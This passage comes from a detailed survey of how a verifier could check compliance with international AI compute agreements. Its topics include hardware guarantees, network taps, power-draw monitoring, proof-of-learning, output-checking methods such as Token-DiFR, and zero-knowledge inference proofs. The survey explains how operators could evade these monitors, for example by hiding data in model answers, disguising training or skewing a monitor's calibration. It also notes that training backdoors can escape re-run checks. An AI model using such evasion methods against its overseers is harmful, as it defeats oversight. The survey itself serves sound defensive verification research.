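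A treaty between rivals adds the problem of untrusted suppliers. Chinese and American inspectors would each have to rely on chips designed by the other country's companies, and either government might have persuaded a designer or factory to build in a secret weakness. Ansari considers this the most serious threat from a state, because a weakness in the design would affect every copy, whereas even a wealthy government could not tamper with thousands of chips one at a time. Governments could share the designs, then take apart a random sample of chips and compare them with the designs under a microscope, but this would be slow and would reveal trade secrets.

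Tampering with individual chips is easier to deal with if it leaves marks, because inspectors can then detect it by examining a small sample, as with requests to return randomly chosen chips. If Tarn had altered 5% of its chips, inspectors who examined 60 chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. Ansari therefore argues that the standard should be chips that show evidence of tampering, like the seals used in nuclear inspections, rather than chips that nobody can break.

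Some flaws are also permanent, because makers can correct much of a chip's software after selling it but can't change its circuits or the start-up program fixed inside it. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Nvidia shipped about that many data-centre chips in 2023. At the same price, replacing all 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count would cost about $600 billion. Waiting would be much cheaper, since owners would eventually replace most of the chips anyway, but the verifier would have to work with flawed chips until then.

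Baker and colleagues suggest avoiding much of this by putting the checks in separate devices. A device that only monitors does not have to be fast, so engineers can keep it simple enough for both sides to examine. The verifier can buy it from a supplier it trusts, and if someone finds a flaw, the owner can replace the device and keep the AI chip. A guarantee processor on a network card has some of these advantages, as do instruments such as network taps, which copy the data passing between machines. But a separate device has less direct access to what happens inside the chip, which makes cheating easier to hide.

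### Who would control the off-switch?

Whoever can withhold a licence can shut down another country's AI industry, and could use this power in a trade dispute or a war. A system that only produces certificates does not create this danger, because the owner always knows what it is being asked to prove and can refuse, though refusing may have consequences.

The third report in the flexHEG series, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), suggests that a licence from any one of several major states should be enough to keep a chip running. No single government could then shut down another's chips, but any state that could issue licences could also keep licensing its own chips while breaking the agreement. The arrangement would therefore work against smugglers and terrorists, but not against the United States or China if both could issue licences.

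If every state had to sign, any one of them could shut down a rival's chips by withholding its signature. Requiring a majority is a compromise. If three of five states had to sign, chips would stop only if three refused. A great power could still be outvoted, and might not accept that risk. Baker and colleagues offer another option, in which a country licenses its own chips but the verifier can see every licence it issues. The verifier would learn about hidden clusters but could not turn off any chips.

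Petrie and Aarne show how to check several signatures in a few lines of code. But Ansari rates joint control of training runs as speculative, because nobody has built a prototype or settled who should hold the keys and what should happen if a party does not respond. Ansari rates off-switches higher, so governments might have a working off-switch before they have a safe way to share control of it.

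Petrie and colleagues would also guarantee a minimum amount of computing that no authority could switch off, which they compare to a bill of rights. Small clusters would always work, and so would approved uses, such as running a model the parties had already judged safe. The guarantee would have to be very difficult to change, so it might also preserve mistakes. For example, the parties could not withdraw their approval of a model that later turned out to be dangerous.

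Shared control creates a further risk if the chips enforce the rules automatically. One country could secretly discover how to unlock its own chips, then refuse to sign the update that would fix the flaw. Its rivals would still be bound by the rules, and might need a long time to unlock their own chips. Under an agreement that only verifies compliance, they could respond as soon as they detected the violation. *International Security Applications* therefore predicts that agreements without automatic enforcement would be more stable in most cases. The exception would be if a country could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking the rules, which the report described as implausible in 2025.

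## How could outside instruments check the use of a known data centre?

Inspectors could attach their own instruments to the data centre without changing the AI chips. The main options are network taps and sensors that measure physical effects of computing, such as power use. These devices are easier for both sides to inspect than an AI chip, and Baker and colleagues say engineers could add them to the millions of chips already in use.

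The instruments supply only raw evidence, which somebody has to compare with the prover's declaration without learning the prover's secrets. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that puts simple monitoring hardware in each data centre and analyses the evidence confidentially in a separate, jointly checked data centre. They judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that governments could after about five years of serious effort.

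### What network taps record

Engineers divide a data centre's traffic into two kinds. "North-south" traffic passes between the building and the outside world, and includes customers' questions, the model's answers and the operator's commands. "East-west" traffic stays inside. Most of it is intermediate results passed between chips, and the rest is data moving to and from storage.

All north-south traffic leaves through a few optical fibres, so tapping it is cheap. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates the upfront cost at less than 0.01% of the cost of the data centre, compared with roughly 0.2% to 1.5% for east-west taps. East-west taps would provide much better evidence, because they would record the exchanges between chips that are training a model together.

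However, a tap captures only the traffic on its own link, so taps between racks would miss a job that fits inside one rack, where chips usually communicate over copper wire. Fibre is easy to tap because a passive splitter can divert some of the light without delaying the rest. Tapping copper requires electronics that read the signal and send it on, and Cankaya expects these to need at least a year of development before manufacturing could begin.

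To protect the prover's secrets, the taps would send the verifier only a hash, the short fingerprint described earlier, and the prover would keep the original data. The verifier would later pick hashes at random, and the prover would have to show that the original data match them. A small sample is enough, as with random checks on chips. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. East-west traffic is too heavy for the taps to process in full, so they would record only random samples of it.

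### Fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which Cankaya and four colleagues published in June 2026, is a design for a tap at the building's edge. Its purpose is to stop an operator from smuggling out the results of undeclared work. Each outgoing packet of data would pass through a "Secure Gateway Device", which would:

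1. overwrite any part of the packet's addressing information that the sender could have used to carry a hidden message. The replacement values are random numbers that the prover and verifier generate jointly, so neither can choose them.
2. hold the packet briefly and release it on a fixed schedule, so that the timing cannot carry a message either.
3. hash the contents and send the hash to the verifier on a separate fibre. A splitter gives the prover a copy, so the prover can check that nothing else is leaving.

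Each side would watch the other's components through splitters like this one. The two governments would therefore not have to agree on a single processor that both trust, which is the main attraction of the design.

The design assumes that guards and inspectors have ruled out every other route from the building, including radio, and that the prover stores everything it sends. For 100,000 chips answering questions at full speed, the paper estimates an upper limit of 1,260 petabytes a year. Hard disks for that would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

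Nobody has built the device. The team's software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at a data centre's edge carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built equipment that cleans packets at that speed, so speed is probably not the main obstacle.

A bigger problem is that an operator could hide information in the model's answers. A verifier who re-runs a job has to tolerate small differences, because results can vary slightly for innocent reasons. The paper estimates that this tolerance would let an operator hide about 0.1 bits of information per token (a word or part of a word). A fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could then leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the computation exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage. By comparison, faked hardware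 failures could leak only about one kilobit a day.

The gateway also does nothing about forbidden work whose results stay inside. Suppose an operator secretly trained a model and used it in the same building to choose the best of ten weapon designs, an answer that would fit in four bits. The design does not limit secret instructions coming in with ordinary traffic either. A verifier therefore needs evidence of what the chips are doing as well as what leaves the building.

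### Who would run the trusted cluster?

When the verifier picks a hash, the prover must show the original data to a machine that both sides accept. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes putting this trusted cluster inside the prover's own facility, disconnected from all outside networks, so that confidential data never leave, even in encrypted form.

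Fast processors in the cluster would handle demanding computation, such as re-running a declared job. Small, simple processors would check hashes, compare results and control the output. Neither country would trust the other's chips, so each would rely on its own simple processors. Several of these would repeat the critical steps so that one corrupted device could not determine the result.

Guards from varied backgrounds and cameras would protect the equipment. The verifier would also install sensors to detect radio or sound signals that might carry data out, and these sensors could send only an alarm. Harack and colleagues consider a jointly verified data centre on neutral ground instead. That would give the prover less opportunity to tamper with the checks, but it would probably have to send its secrets abroad.

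The strict limit on output prevents theft of a model. A one-terabyte model contains eight trillion bits. If each check released a single bit, for "pass" or "fail", and the cluster ran a million checks a day, a verifier who had corrupted every check would need about 22,000 years to copy the model. Small secrets are harder to protect, because one bit is enough to reveal whether a developer trained its model on a particular document. The two sides would therefore have to agree on the questions as well as the length of the answers.

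They would also have to agree on what to do when a check fails. A mismatched hash could mean that the prover cheated or that a memory chip had a fault. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day, so even an error rate of one in a million would produce false alarms daily. If the verifier treated each one as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse. But if both sides got used to dismissing them, a cheat could pass off a real violation as a malfunction. Cankaya proposes that investigators demand more and more disclosure until they can tell whether the cause was cheating or a fault, but has not worked out the procedure.

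### Can power use reveal hidden training?

A power meter records none of the prover's data, and the prover's software cannot alter its readings. In training, chips typically compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Inference for many customers at once lacks this rhythm. Heat sensors would measure much the same thing, but temperature probably changes too slowly to show the rhythm. Heat readings would be more useful for revealing chips powered by an unmetered supply.

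The best results come from probes close to the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and took ten million readings a second. They distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models that their classifier had not been trained on. They then tried four ways of disguising training. One cut detection to between 48% and 88%, but a further test for changes in the model's weights raised it to at least 98%.

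*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) instead uses the chips' built-in sensors. It draws on more than 100 hours of readings from jobs that included 59 kinds of disguised training. Nothing has to be installed, but the readings pass through hardware that the prover controls.

A classifier may fail against a disguise that nobody thought of. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, avoids this by recording only the work that the operator has declared and treating anything else as suspicious. On one H200, the method caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour.

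The monitor's weak point is the recording of declared work, because the operator might secretly train a model while the verifier is recording. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm level made the monitor completely miss one kind of hidden training. The monitor still raised no alarms on declared work and still recognised ordinary training, so a simple test would not have revealed the problem. Kimpson used a small model and did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise to avoid detection.

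A power meter for a whole building would be much easier to install than thousands of probes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, find that two readings a second would be enough. Their method follows the rhythm of training in the building's power use, even when that rhythm drifts. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, and wrongly flagged 1% of the periods without a large training run. Of eight disguises, only large variations in the amount of work between updates to the weights substantially reduced detection. The strongest version hid training in 73% of five-minute periods, but a full day of monitoring caught 87% of such runs. In a small experiment, this disguise also required 93% more compute to produce an equally good model.

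All the power readings in that study are simulated, and the inference readings come from a model that the team has not compared with a real facility. The method could also misclassify other work with a regular rhythm as training. An operator with enough batteries could smooth out the rhythm before it reached the meter, though the verifier could then meter the batteries. If the agreement allowed some training on the site, finding a training rhythm would not show a violation.

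The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the two may come to look more alike. Developers are also making finished models more capable by giving them more compute at inference, so a site that does no training could still be dangerous.

### Does the declared work add up?

Compute accounting compares the work the prover declares with the work its chips could have done. At 40% of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days. If the declared jobs add up to only 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP is unaccounted for, which is twice the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

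But nobody knows in advance that the chips ran at 40% of peak. The share they reach, their utilisation, depends on the job, the software and the network. The size of the gap depends heavily on the figure the verifier assumes:

| Assumed utilisation | Work the chips could have done (FLOP) | Unexplained (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 8.0 × 10²⁴ | Almost none |
| 35% | 9.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 40% | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
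| 45% | 1.17 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

An honest operator with a slow network might have reached only 31% utilisation, and a verifier who assumed 40% would wrongly suspect it of a large secret training run. A dishonest operator who had reached 40% could claim 31% and hide a run of that size. To rule out a gap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the verifier would have to know the utilisation to within about four percentage points, or 0.4 points if there were 100,000 chips. The verifier could re-run part of a declared job and time it, or calculate how fast the job should run, but Baker and colleagues list that calculation as an open research problem.

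Measuring total energy use can miss hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. The energy used per operation varied about 25-fold, depending mainly on the format of the numbers and partly on their values. An operator can therefore do the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for other work. In one demonstration, two runs used the same total energy, but one hid extra work equal to 41% of what the chip could do in that time at peak speed. The theoretical maximum was 116%, which is above 100% because hidden work can use a simpler number format that the chip processes faster.

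The most that could stay hidden falls to 5.9% of peak capacity if the verifier also re-runs the declared work, knows how fast the chips were running, and is right about what kind of work the operator might be hiding. No current method would let the verifier establish the chips' speed independently. Even if all these conditions were met, 5.9% of the peak capacity of the 10,000 H100s in the example would be 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is above the strictest proposed limit. That figure is only an illustration, because Kimpson and colleagues measured individual A100s and have no version of the formula for a whole data centre. On present evidence, power readings are much better at showing what kind of work chips are doing than how much.

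### Proving that memory is empty

A secret job has to store its weights and data somewhere. The verifier could make them harder to hide by requiring the prover to show, at unpredictable times, that a chip's memory holds nothing hidden. In the usual method, the verifier sends enough random data to fill the whole memory and then asks for a hash of all of it. Random data cannot be compressed, so the chip can answer quickly only if the new data have overwritten everything else. The prover would then have to reload the secret job's weights to continue it, and taps on the links to storage could record that.

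The proof covers only the memory that the verifier fills. A copy could survive in the server's ordinary memory or on its disks unless the verifier wiped or monitored those too. Each wipe also interrupts legitimate work. Cankaya therefore treats wiping as an additional defence. The engineering firm Amodo is currently working on it.

### The first pilots

Amodo is also building a pilot that combines network taps with re-execution on a rack of H200s. The pilot uses DiFR, a method that checks a model's answers by computing them again and allowing for small numerical differences. Amodo's account gives no results from the combined system. Kimpson's power recordings came from an H200 that Amodo hosts.

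The start-up Lucid Computing is focusing on whether such systems survive an attack. According to its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the company is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers, with 16 H100 chips in total, inside a government-funded research institute. The equipment is meant to check where the chips are, what they are used for and which model they have loaded. It relies partly on Confidential Computing in the chips themselves, so the project does not test outside instruments alone.

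The institute's own specialists will try to break the system. They write the test plan, and Lucid does not see it in advance. Before testing, the two sides agree on how to publish the results, including failures. This makes the project more informative than a company testing its own product, but the project has not published any results yet.

One of Lucid's targets is to estimate compute from power use with an error of at most 10%. For the 10,000 H100s in the example, a 10% error would be about 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as the strictest treaty would allow for an entire training run. Meeting the target on standard benchmarks would also be weak evidence that the method works against an operator who deliberately varies the energy used per operation, so the red team's attempts to falsify power readings will matter more.

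The project is due to last 18 months. Lucid says its system is not good enough for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to expand it from two servers to 100,000 chips. It expects the hardest part to be the number of devices a site that size would need, and proving that each is installed correctly.

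## How could a verifier confirm that a training run or output is what its developer says?

Before testing Tarn's model, a verifier must confirm that the declared data and code produced it and that customers' answers come from it. The verifier can repeat small, randomly chosen parts of the work inside a trusted cluster and compare the results with Tarn's records. A cryptographic method can also check answers without giving the verifier the model's weights. Checks on answers are much more developed than checks on training.

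### Re-running parts of a training run

Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that repeating a whole training run would take as much compute as the original. A verifier can repeat parts of the run if the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. To check the segment between two checkpoints, the verifier loads the first, trains on the data the developer says it used in that segment, and compares the result with the second.

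Jia and colleagues introduced this method in 2021 as "proof-of-learning", so that people could show they had done the work of training a model, for example in a dispute over who owns it. Shavit adapted it to check whether large training runs comply with rules. The developer would keep a transcript containing the checkpoints, the order of the data and the settings, including the random seed.

A regulator also needs to know that the developer used only the declared data. Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call evidence of this "proof-of-training-data". Re-training more than a few segments of the run would take too much compute, so they add tests that a verifier can run on every segment with little compute. One test looks for sudden jumps in the model's error on data held back from training. Another measures how much the weights changed between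 checkpoints.

Tarn must not know in advance which segments the verifier will choose, or it could prepare a convincing record of only those. *SciCheck* (2026), a recent system for checking scientists' training runs, handles this as follows:

1. The scientist computes a hash of each checkpoint, then combines the hashes repeatedly until only one remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the final hash is its root. Changing any checkpoint would change the root, which the scientist records on a shared ledger.
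2. A random number that did not exist until then, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain, determines which segments to check.
3. The scientist keeps those segments, deletes the other checkpoints and continues training.
4. The verifier re-runs the chosen segments and measures how far each result is from the recorded weights, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment.

With 10,000 checkpoints, Tarn would need to show only about 14 hashes to prove that a particular checkpoint belonged to the tree.

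### How many segments are enough?

Suppose a fraction *f* of the segments is false. A segment chosen at random is genuine with probability 1 − *f*, so *n* independent choices are all genuine with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of choosing at least one false segment is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the segments are false and the verifier re-runs 300 chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. As a rule of thumb, if a fraction *f* of the segments is false, a 95% chance takes about 3/*f* re-runs. The total number of segments hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

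The length of each segment does affect how much compute the check takes. Suppose Tarn spends 150 days training one model on all 20,000 chips and divides the run into 10,000 segments. Re-running 300 of them would take 3% of the original compute, or about 2.2 million chip-hours. A trusted cluster of 1,000 equally fast chips would need three months to do this.

Segments a tenth as long would cut that to nine days, but Tarn would then have 100,000 checkpoints. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that one copy of a model with 405 billion weights takes up about 810 GB. Storing 100,000 copies would take 81 petabytes. The deletion step in *SciCheck* avoids most of this storage, provided the verifier samples often enough during training.

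Random checks are likely to miss rare violations. If only one of the 10,000 segments is false, re-running 300 has a 3% chance of finding it.

### When a re-run finds nothing wrong

The formula gives the chance of choosing a false segment, but re-running that segment may not expose the fraud. Two honest runs normally end with slightly different weights, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a small but important change might fall within the tolerance. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. A developer can add one with only a few data points, so proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data could both miss it.

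A record can also be misleading when nearly every segment is genuine. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer could join segments from different training runs and present them as a single run. Only the join would be false, as in the one-in-10,000 case above. They therefore consider it a better defence to run tests that take little compute on every segment, since a sudden change in the weights might reveal the join. They also suggest requiring the developer to use the data in a verifiably random order, and checking that the code has the structure of ordinary training.

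Tarn might also train on secret data first and begin its record afterwards. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to license training data, raises this possibility. The record therefore has to start from the initial weights, and the verifier has to confirm that they are untrained. Even a perfect record of one run cannot rule out a second, secret run, so the verifier still needs compute accounting.

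### Making training exactly repeatable

Honest runs of the same training differ because chips round numbers. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they split long sums into parts and may combine those parts in a different order each time. Training repeats such sums for weeks, so the small errors accumulate.

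Engineers can remove the differences by fixing the order of every sum, as Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn did for Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. Their software also fixes how each chip rounds, the random numbers and the order of the data. Anyone can replay a step of the training on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia chip or an Apple computer and get the same result, down to the last bit. The verifier no longer needs to allow for small differences, so one altered data point in a re-run step should cause a mismatch.

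However, exact repetition does not make the sample any larger. Gensyn has many volunteers check different steps until they have covered the whole run. They can do this because the company published the data, code and checkpoints. Tarn's would be secret, and checking every step inside a trusted cluster would cost at least as much as the original training.

Fixing the order also slows computation, especially if different types of chip must agree. The slowdown is smaller if the verifier uses the same hardware as the developer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. But they also find that, for one common way of splitting a large model across chips, existing settings for repeatable results reduce communication speed by 64% to 89%, and they propose new software to avoid this.

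### Why the same question can get different answers

The verifier also has to confirm that the answers customers receive come from the model that was tested. This is already a commercial problem, because companies that sell access to a model can save money by substituting a cheaper version. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave outputs that did not fit the published weights.

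Re-running an answer takes much less computation than re-running training, but rounding can change the result here too. A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a score for each possible next token, and the software then picks one, usually with some randomness. Rounding depends on the order in which chips add numbers, and that order differs between chips and software versions. It can also change with the size of the batch, the group of customers' requests that a chip normally processes together. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the software picks, and every later token is then computed from a different text.

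A verifier can't confirm an output just by rerunning the prompt and comparing the texts, because the same model can give different answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though the software always picked the token with the highest score.

### Checking one token with Token-DiFR

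Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, measures whether rounding could plausibly explain the differences. The provider and the verifier use the same random seed, so they add the same random number to each token's score. The software picks the token with the highest total. (A setting called temperature multiplies the random numbers, and is 1 in this example.)

Suppose an answer from Tarn begins "Tomorrow we expect" and continues with "snow". The verifier runs its own copy of the model on the same text. To keep the example short, assume only three tokens are possible:

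| Token | Verifier's score | Shared random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 5.00 | 0.30 | 5.30 |
| snow | 4.60 | 0.68 | 5.28 |
| sun | 2.00 | 1.10 | 3.10 |

The verifier would have picked "rain". Token-DiFR subtracts the total for Tarn's token, "snow", from the highest total, which gives 5.30 − 5.28 = 0.02. A slight rounding difference could have put "snow" ahead on Tarn's chips, so this gap is hardly suspicious. The gap would have been zero if Tarn's token had been "rain", and 2.20 if it had been "sun", which rounding is very unlikely to explain.

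One token is rarely enough evidence, so the verifier averages the gaps over many tokens, capping very large ones so that a few do not dominate the average. Suppose that in 300 tokens from an honest provider, 294 match and the other six have an average gap of 0.05, so the overall average is 0.001. If a provider using a degraded model has 15 mismatches in 300 tokens, with an average gap of 0.4, its overall average is 0.02. A threshold of, say, 0.005 would separate the two. In practice, the verifier sets the threshold by measuring honest runs on every combination of hardware and software it will accept.

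The verifier already has the finished answer, so it can process all the tokens at once, which is often three to five times as fast as generating them. The provider's only extra work is sharing the seed.

The shared seed also makes cheating harder. Without it, a verifier can only check whether each token was a likely choice. Karvonen and colleagues defeated this test by adjusting a compressed model's temperature until its outputs looked about as likely as the real model's, but Token-DiFR still detected the compressed model.

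### How well it works

Over 98% of tokens matched exactly between an honest provider and the verifier. The main form of cheating tested was 4-bit compression, in which the provider stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 to save money. Token-DiFR detected this with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens.

AUC, the area under the curve, measures how well a score separates two groups. Here it is the probability that a random text sample from a cheating provider gets a more suspicious score than a random sample from an honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Karvonen and colleagues use a stricter version that considers only thresholds at which no more than 1% of honest samples cause a false alarm. Under a treaty that required checking millions of samples, each alarm would need a second, longer check.

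The tests used three fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on Nvidia A100 and H200 chips. Smaller changes took more text to detect. When the provider compressed only the model's working memory of the conversation to 8 bits, the verifier typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect it.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard method missed two small changes when the verifier had to accept several hardware set-ups as honest. In the first change, the provider raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. In the second, the software picked at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time. The verifier could detect both when it used the same set-up as the provider or gave more weight to rare large gaps. Recording exactly which hardware and software produced each answer could therefore improve detection under an agreement.

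A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares the model's internal values, which differ in a degraded model even when it picks the same token. The provider and verifier use a shared seed to compress these values into short fingerprints, then measure the distance between them. The method detected 4-bit compression of the model with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens. It also sent 25% to 75% less data than existing methods such as the one in *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025).

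Activation-DiFR cannot show that the approved model wrote the text. Tarn could take text from any source, run it through the approved model and submit genuine fingerprints. This would save no compute, so it would not help a provider cut costs, but a provider could use it to pass off a forbidden model's answers as an approved model's. A treaty verifier would therefore also need Token-DiFR or something like it.

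### Repeating an answer exactly

If a verifier tolerates any difference between a model's original answers and a rerun, an operator has room to cheat, including by hiding messages in the answers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that a verifier can often require an exact match. Answers repeated on various Nvidia chips with ordinary software were identical whenever the conditions were the same. The verifier needs to know the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the provider split the model across chips, and the size of each batch. Most of these rarely change, so the main extra burden is recording the batch size, a single whole number, at each step.

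The exceptions were a few compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. An agreement could prohibit such software, since alternatives exist.

The verifier does not need the same chips as the developer. Cankaya built a program that imitates the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor, and in one test it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. The program is slow, but a verifier checks only a sample. Cankaya's figures imply that checking 3,200 answers a day from a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would take at least 30 server processors.

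Rounding errors can then serve as evidence. If Tarn secretly added its own requests to a batch, the larger batch could slightly change the declared answers. But when models processed prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, batch size stopped affecting the results, so extra requests might not show up in those answers.

Cankaya tested the imitation program only on a small model, Qwen3 4B, and has not extended it to "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Most leading models now work this way. The study also covers only inference. Training software adds numbers in an unpredictable order more often than inference software does, although developers of leading models increasingly prefer repeatable alternatives.

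### Proofs that hide the model

All these methods require the verifier, or a trusted cluster, to have the weights. A zero-knowledge proof would remove that requirement, because it convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, it would prove that the model whose fingerprint Tarn published earlier produced this answer to this prompt.

Software first turns the model's computation into a huge set of equations that all hold only if every step is correct. Tarn commits to the intermediate values, and the verifier then tests the equations at a random point. If Tarn had changed any step, the two sides of a combined equation would be different polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so a point chosen at random from around 10³⁷ would almost certainly be one where they disagree. Proofs can therefore detect a single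 wrong step, which random re-runs usually miss.

These proofs used to be far too slow. In 2024, the zkLLM system took 986 seconds to commit to a model with 13 billion weights and 803 seconds to prove one pass through it, according to Karvonen and colleagues. Participants in a May 2026 workshop on AI verification still described real-time proofs for leading models as a prospect for "coming years", according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

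Two systems released in November 2026 are much faster. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents FlashProve, which Anthropic built with academic collaborators, partly as a possible tool for verifying agreements to pace AI development. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system from the company MoonMath.ai. The FlashProve figures below come from *Sable* and two news reports, *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

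| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion weights, about 17 billion used per token | Qwen2.5-32B: 32 billion weights |
| Speed on one chip | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second |
| Cost compared with running the model | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
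| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| What it checks | One token by default | Every token, including the random choices |

The two overhead figures use different baselines, so they do not show that Sable has lower overhead. FlashProve is much faster than the only previous proof of Llama 4 Maverick, which took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. At its average speed, FlashProve proves that many in about nine seconds.

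Neither system yet does everything a treaty would need. By default, FlashProve proves only that one token is the model's top choice after the preceding text. A looser option covers every token in a reply but does not check the random choices or whether the provider cut the reply short. Sable checks all of this, but each proof reveals a little about the weights, and someone could reconstruct them from about 20,000 proofs. Sable is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

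Both systems also replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because the equations cannot handle ordinary rounding. This changes the model's behaviour slightly. The top choice of FlashProve's version differed from the original's for 6.8% of tokens in one set of texts and 9.4% in another, and Sable's differed for about 14%. Tarn would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers, and inspectors would have to run their safety tests on that version too.

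A verifier can reduce the computation needed by asking for proofs of only a random sample of answers. If 0.1% of Tarn's answers came from an undeclared model, a sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At FlashProve's speed, proving 3,000 requests of 1,024 tokens would take one H100 about eight hours. Tarn would have to commit to all its answers before the verifier chose the sample, which network taps could ensure. The eight-hour estimate is too low for long conversations, because 1,024 tokens is less than a thousand words and longer texts need more work per token.

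FlashProve's security still depends on its code. The team proved the protocol's main guarantees in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running programs all match. It has released a slower verifier written in Lean, which gave the same result as the fast one on every test proof. The program that creates proofs has no such check. A bug there could not make a correct verifier accept a false proof, but it might leak the weights, which would matter more to Tarn than to whoever is checking the proof.

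Other researchers save time by accepting weaker guarantees. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) commits to a computation in 163 pieces and proves only five of them. For Llama-2-70B this took 21 minutes, though preparing the whole-number computation took another 13.5 hours. If one piece were false, a single check would have about a 3% chance of finding it, but someone who kept cheating would probably be caught within a hundred checks.

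*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a method that commits to a 7-billion-weight model's computation in 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove such a computation. In exchange for this speed, the new method relies on assumptions about how different models' internal values differ, and each proof reveals some of the model's weights.

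### Could a developer prove its training?

Proving training is much harder, because a run has an enormous number of steps and each one also changes the weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote an estimate by Baker and colleagues that existing methods would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs that take 41 to 59 seconds to create and less than half a second to check. But it certifies the outcome of training, while some earlier systems prove individual steps, so its speed does not show that proving every step of a large run is now affordable.

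In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed proving only randomly chosen training steps. Before training, Tarn would publish hashes of its data, code and initial weights, and at every step it would publish hashes of selected intermediate results. An inspector would pick a step, and Tarn would repeat it on its own chips and prove that the results matched the hashes, without revealing the data or weights. The proof would cover the rounded arithmetic that the chips performed, so Tarn would not need a whole-number version of the model.

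Tarn could still invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place, so the design also uses network taps to record what the servers sent one another. The taps would not capture traffic between chips in the same server.

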